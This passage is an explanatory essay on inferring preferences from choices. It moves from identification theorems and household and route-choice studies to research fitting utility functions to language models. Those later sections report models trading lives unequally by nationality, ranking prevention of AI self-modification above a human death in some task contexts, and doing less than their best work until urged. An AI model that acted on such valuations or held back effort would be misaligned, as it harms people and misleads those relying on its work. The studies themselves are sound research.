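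Chambers and Turansick also show that an observer can identify every mixture of the rankings on a list only if the list has at most (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 rankings, where n is the number of options. This maximum is 18 of the 24 possible rankings for four options, 50 of the 120 for five, and fewer than one in 200 for nine. Some edge decomposable lists reach it. Edge decomposability is sufficient for identification but not necessary, since the paper gives a list of eight rankings that is not edge decomposable but still allows it.

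### Offering gambles

With gambles, the observer can ask about two preferences in a single choice. Gul and Pesendorfer, the defenders of mindless economics, proved in 2006 that choice frequencies identify a mixture if everyone maximises expected utility. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives a short proof for sums of money. Suppose everyone's utility is 0 for nothing and 1 for £30, and two towns have the following residents:

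| | Utility of £10 | Utility of £20 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Leeds | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Other half of Leeds | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Half of York | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Other half of York | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Questions about £10 alone or £20 alone produce the same totals in both towns, as the separate fruit bowls did. But if the observer offers a choice between a coin toss for £10 or £20 and a 65 per cent chance of £30, half of Leeds and all of York take the chance of £30. By varying the probabilities, the observer can learn how every weighted sum of the two utilities is distributed. Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved that these distributions determine how often each pair of utilities occurs together.

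Allais's paradox tests the assumption that everyone maximises expected utility. If they do, the same share of people must take the safer option in both of his choices. Lin shows that the mixture remains identified if people also dislike disappointment to different degrees. Under weighted expected utility, another extension, the mixture is identified with three prizes but not with four or more.

### Types defined by what they never choose

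In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) work with the total number of people who choose each option from a single set. They divide people into types and assume only that the observer knows which options each type might choose. In a canteen that serves salad, fish and steak, vegans take only salad, pescatarians take salad or fish, and everyone else may take anything.

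The main condition is that the observer can pair each type with a different option it might choose. Here vegans can be paired with salad, pescatarians with fish and the rest with steak. If no such pairing exists, as with three types who eat only salad and fish, there are always different mixtures of types that produce the same totals. If one exists, changing the mixture almost always changes the totals. For it to always do so, no two separate groups of types may have exactly the same options between them. For example, two types who both eat salad and fish might choose them in the same proportions.

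This guarantee applies only when the mixtures being compared share the same assumptions about how often each type takes each dish. Suppose 50 per cent of diners take salad, 30 per cent fish and 20 per cent steak, and pescatarians choose evenly between their two dishes. If the unrestricted diners choose evenly among all three, they make up 60 per cent of the canteen and pescatarians 20 per cent. If the unrestricted diners always take steak, they make up 20 per cent and pescatarians 60 per cent. The observer can check the pairing without any data, but needs to know how often each type takes each dish to calculate the mixture.

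### Watching the same person again

Repeated observation can reveal those habits. Kops and colleagues prove that three choices from each person can be enough to identify both the mixture and how often each type takes each option, but two are not. The canteen meets their conditions, so a record of three lunches per diner would almost always suffice. This requires the mixture to stay the same and each diner's choices to be independent of one another given their type. Someone who avoids eating the same dish twice in a row would violate the independence condition.

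Following individuals also deals with the problem that different people may choose from different bowls. The results about fruit assume that each bowl faces the same mixture of people. If cherry lovers come down early, before the cherries run out, there will be fewer of them among the guests who choose from a bowl without cherries. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) calculates how far this could distort the totals, and shows that data from several markets with different mixtures can remove the uncertainty under a further restriction on who faces which options.

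Recording two choices per guest is enough to tell the two hotels apart. Guests who take an apple over a banana also take cherries over a dragonfruit at the Albion, but take the dragonfruit at the Bristol. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) uses such records, which link choices from several sets, to identify a unique mixture of preferences where separate totals for each set cannot.

If the draws are moods in one person, the observer needs to see two choices made in the same mood to tell them from slips. Suppose Ruth chooses between an apple and a banana and then, at the same breakfast, between an apple and cherries. If she has one ranking and makes independent slips 30 per cent of the time, she rejects the apple both times at about 2 per cent of breakfasts. If she wakes up each day with one of the six rankings, in the same proportions as the hotel's guests, she rejects it both times at 10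 per cent of breakfasts. But if her mood can change completely between the two choices, both explanations predict about 2 per cent, and no number of breakfasts would show which was right.

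## What attempts to recover preferences have found

Real choices are fewer and messier than the theorems require. Researchers who fit a utility function to them have to decide which choices to count as errors, and they usually test the function by predicting choices they left out of the fit. Carl's reward predicted everything Bea did until her discount factor changed, so accurate predictions are stronger evidence for a function when the predicted choices differ from the ones used to fit it.

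### Budgets, milk and financial risks

Economists rarely find a perfectly consistent shopper, so they measure how inconsistent each one is. The woman who broke the weak axiom spent £9 each week when the other week's basket would have cost £6. The contradiction disappears if the observer counts a basket as affordable only when it would have cost less than two thirds of what she spent. Her efficiency score is therefore 0.67, on a scale where a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

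Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman used this kind of score in a 2014 experiment with a panel of Dutch households. Each person repeatedly divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out, and the exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round. Scores varied widely. By Afriat's theorem, a perfect score of 1 means that some utility function fits the choices, but it does not show that the person weighed the risks. Someone who simply made both accounts pay the same amount every time would also score 1.

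To recover a particular function from such choices, economists usually assume its general form. In 2018 Yoram Halevy, Dotan Persitz and Lanny Zrill compared two ways of fitting one. The first selects the function whose best options lie closest to those the person chose. The second selects the function whose ranking conflicts least with the ranking the choices revealed. The researchers then offered people new pairs of options on which the two fitted functions disagreed, and the second method predicted the choices better. This was a demanding test because the new choice sets were of a different kind from those used for fitting. But both functions had the same assumed form, so even the one that predicted better could still be wrong.

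Shopping records often contain too few purchases to fit a utility function to each household. Ian Crawford and Krishna Pendakur therefore asked how many utility functions were needed to explain Danish households' purchases of different kinds of milk. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) reports that a single function could explain at most two thirds of the observations, and that five were needed to explain the choices of all 500 subjects.

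The figure of five depends on the assumption that nobody made a mistake. Liang instead adds a preference only if it explains enough choices that would otherwise count as errors. In her version of Luce and Raiffa's restaurant, diners switch rankings when frogs' legs are on the menu, and they occasionally choose by mistake. One ranking explains 47 per cent of their choices and two explain 93 per cent. A third adds only 3 percentage points, though explaining every choice takes six. When she applies the same reasoning to the milk purchases, some of the five preferences look like noise. Both counts describe past purchases and do not show how the households would respond to new prices.

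People may also choose differently in different parts of life. In 2012 Liran Einav and colleagues compared people's decisions in six financial domains. According to Liang, a common risk preference could explain all six decisions for just over 30 per cent of the people studied. The comparison directly tests whether a preference inferred from some domains holds in another. But as with Tess's bets, the economist has to assume what each person believes. A woman who buys generous dental insurance and puts her pension into shares may be cautious about dental bills and bold about investments, or she may expect to need a lot of dental work. The result therefore does not show that the remaining people have unstable tastes.

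### Routes and tennis serves

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred what travellers want from a route using 110 million trips by people navigating with Google Maps. The reward for a route is the sum of the rewards for its road segments, which depend on features such as predicted travel time and surface. The largest version of the model also has an adjustable number for every segment, which brings the total to 360 million parameters.

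The researchers held back trips from later dates and checked how often the route with the highest reward exactly matched the one the traveller took. They compared the learned reward with two simpler rules. One picks the fastest route, and the other adds hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

| Exact matches | Driving, worldwide | Driving, nine cities | Mopeds and scooters, nine cities |
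|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned reward | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The reported 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality is relative to the rule with penalties. For driving worldwide it amounts to about 7 percentage points, and the learned reward still fails to predict the exact route half the time. "Quality" here means agreement with the routes travellers took, and the study did not measure whether they were better off.

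A mistake in the map of Nottingham shows how a reward can improve forecasts without describing what anyone wants. The map marks one road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers use the road anyway, so the learned reward gives the gated stretch a large bonus. The bonus compensates for the map's error and doesn't imply that drivers like passing a gate. If someone corrected the map but kept the reward, the program might send drivers out of their way to use that road.

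We also learn little from forecasts about how drivers decide. Barnes and colleagues fitted the same kind of reward with three planners. In one, drivers judge each turn by the best route that follows it, with softmax errors. In another, they take account of every route that follows. In the third, they consider every route up to a certain distance and only the best one beyond it. In the nine cities, these planners matched 49.9, 50.1 and 50.3 per cent of drives, so the data barely distinguish the three accounts of drivers' mistakes.

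The held-back trips were on the same road network as the others. Rewards learned in one region predicted routes less well elsewhere. Barnes and colleagues attribute this to local preferences, though local conditions missing from the map could have the same effect. Some travellers presumably also followed the app's suggestions, which the method would count as a preference for those roads. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same routes, and that some of what the method learned will not reflect travellers' true preferences.

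In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of such methods, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) argue that testing a method on held-back trips measures only how well it predicts. To test whether it has recovered preferences, researchers need interventions, or data from a source whose preferences they already know. For example, if a city closed a bridge or introduced a toll, they could check whether the reward inferred before the change predicted the new routes. Tran and colleagues find little evidence of this kind for transport.

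In a tennis study reported by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues infer a server's beliefs by assuming that he cares only about winning the game. This is easier to defend than most assumptions about what people want, but the inferred beliefs still depend heavily on it. If a player keeps serving to one side when the other would win more points, the assumption implies that he misjudges his chances, though he might instead be protecting a sore shoulder. Serves from new matches would show whether the inferred beliefs predict his behaviour, but they could not separate these explanations if his shoulder was still sore.

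### Utility functions for language models

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns to write replies by processing large amounts of text. Researchers can ask it thousands of questions, starting afresh each time, so they do not run short of data, as they do with people.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. They gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

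Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is one half, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

Functions of this form predicted held-back choices more accurately for larger models. This is a fairly easy test, though, because each held-back pair contains outcomes that the function has already scored in other pairs. The largest models chose in circles, as Ines did with her fruit, in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples sampled.

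Mazeika and colleagues also ran two tests that went beyond such pairs. In the first, larger models' valuations of gambles were closer to the average utility of the prizes, which is the value expected utility theory requires. In the second, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. They also found that a simple formula could estimate the utilities from a large model's internal activity. Choices alone could not provide this evidence, but it does not show that the model uses that information when it chooses.

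When a choice is close, even advanced models sometimes pick whichever option is labelled A, or whichever is labelled B. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and average the answers, which turns such a pair into a tie. They argue that the model is expressing indifference, citing as evidence that averaging makes the fitted functions better at predicting held-back choices. But Rubinstein and Salant's employer, who always hired the candidate in the top file, would also produce a tie, without having compared the candidates.

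The paper's most striking results are exchange rates, such as its estimate that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, the researchers assume that N lives from a country have a utility of a ln N + b, and estimate a and b for each country. If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is exp((b_Japan − b_US)/a). A difference in b of 2.3a gives a rate of 10, while 1.6a gives a rate of 5. Fairly small changes in the fitted utilities can therefore change the rate a great deal.

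### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results held when they translated or reworded the question, added typing errors or changed the labels. They also placed the question after long passages of unrelated code. In two OpenAI models, the utilities from different versions correlated strongly.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger change by varying the task in which the choice arose. Five models made over 1.2 million choices, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one model's rankings of countries, changing the task made a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons, and rewording did so in 10 per cent.

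They also fitted utilities to 50 outcomes in each context. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two contexts. But on average 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. Such ratios can vary greatly when one utility is close to zero, but even the value of a human life relative to large sums of money typically varied by a factor of 1.89. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death might occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

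A fixed utility could still describe the models' choices if a life saved in a school essay and a life saved in a news article counted as different outcomes, but it could not then predict choices in untested contexts. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences change or only their predictions of what the reader expects.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the options instead. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study, wrote three better and three worse versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

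On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of these sequences passed. The models generally picked the better version when they compared the two directly. GPT-5.4 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off did so 99 per cent of the time, but only 41.3 per cent of its sequences against other outcomes passed. With reasoning switched on, 58.6 per cent passed.

The test is strict, because one reversed answer out of 20 at a single step can fail a whole sequence. Most sequences still rose overall, and a simple statistical model could predict held-back choices well from the quality of the version. Ajayi and colleagues argue from this that choices can be predictable even when the preferences behind them are incoherent. They assume that each intended improvement really is one, which they checked with human reviewers and another language model.

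The form of answer requested also affects which preferences are recovered. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to value flights, apartments and hotels for a user who had described their preferences. Suppose a model says that the user would pay at most $300 for flight X and $400 for flight Y. If X costs $250 and Y costs $280, the user gains $50 from X and $120 from Y, so Y's price could rise by $70 before the two were equally good. If the model says $20 when asked directly how much Y's price could rise before that point, no single utility in dollars fits all three answers.

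Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies, particularly between these two kinds of question, and random variation between answers did not cause them. They allow each item any utility but assume that an extra dollar always matters equally to the user. Someone on a tight budget could violate that assumption without being inconsistent. The answers are also the models' estimates of another person's preferences, so they are not direct evidence of what the models themselves prefer.

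### One noisy ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suspect that the models' inconsistent choices come from several rankings, as with the hotel guests. They asked seven models to compare every pair within each of four 50-item lists. Two lists called for judgements, one about jokes and the other about whom a runaway car should hit, and two concerned facts about city populations and isotope half-lives.

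Their first test checks for *strong stochastic transitivity*. If x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, then x should beat z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Nearly all the models' records violated this condition by more than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

This rules out a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every item. But the model Mazeika and colleagues used lets some outcomes be noisier than others, so it can violate the condition with only one ranking. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 8, 0.5 and 0.5. Then x beats y 63 per cent of the time and y beats z 84 per cent of the time, but x beats z only 75 per cent of the time.

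Circles are harder to explain this way, because in that model the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, another OpenAI model. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. But a list of 50 items contains 19,600 triples, so a few circles could arise by chance.

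The researchers then fitted mixtures of up to five rankings. In most cases the mixture predicted held-back pairs at least as well as a single ranking with softmax errors, and its advantage was greatest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. They did not compare it with a single ranking whose noise varies between items. On simulated data, where they knew the true rankings, their method reliably recovered up to four rankings but did worse with five, so the estimate of 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B's moral choices may be less reliable.

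A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of American cities, two of its fitted rankings put Denver third and the main one put it 41st. Denver is 19th. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as confusion about particular items, but they interpret mixtures of rankings in moral choices as competing values. The same kind of calculation produced both results, so the difference in interpretation has to rest on what the questions are about. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the inferred rankings.

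### Whether models work for what they choose

If a fitted utility describes what a model wants, one might expect the model to work harder for outcomes with high utility. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models. They first fitted utilities using the method of Mazeika and colleagues, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting.

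They then asked the models to write four kinds of competition entry, including essays and translations. In each prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked that outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the promises. Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance.

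The judges could detect differences in effort. Entries won 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged the model to do its best. The promised outcomes also had some effect, since entries written to fund a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor. That effect may come from training models to avoid helping with harmful projects.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. The fitted utilities may still be meaningful, because a model might treat the sponsor's promise as fiction. A failure to respond to incentives also does not always show a lack of preference, since a conscientious employee may do her best whatever the bonus. But these models had not been doing their best, because their work improved when they were urged to try harder.
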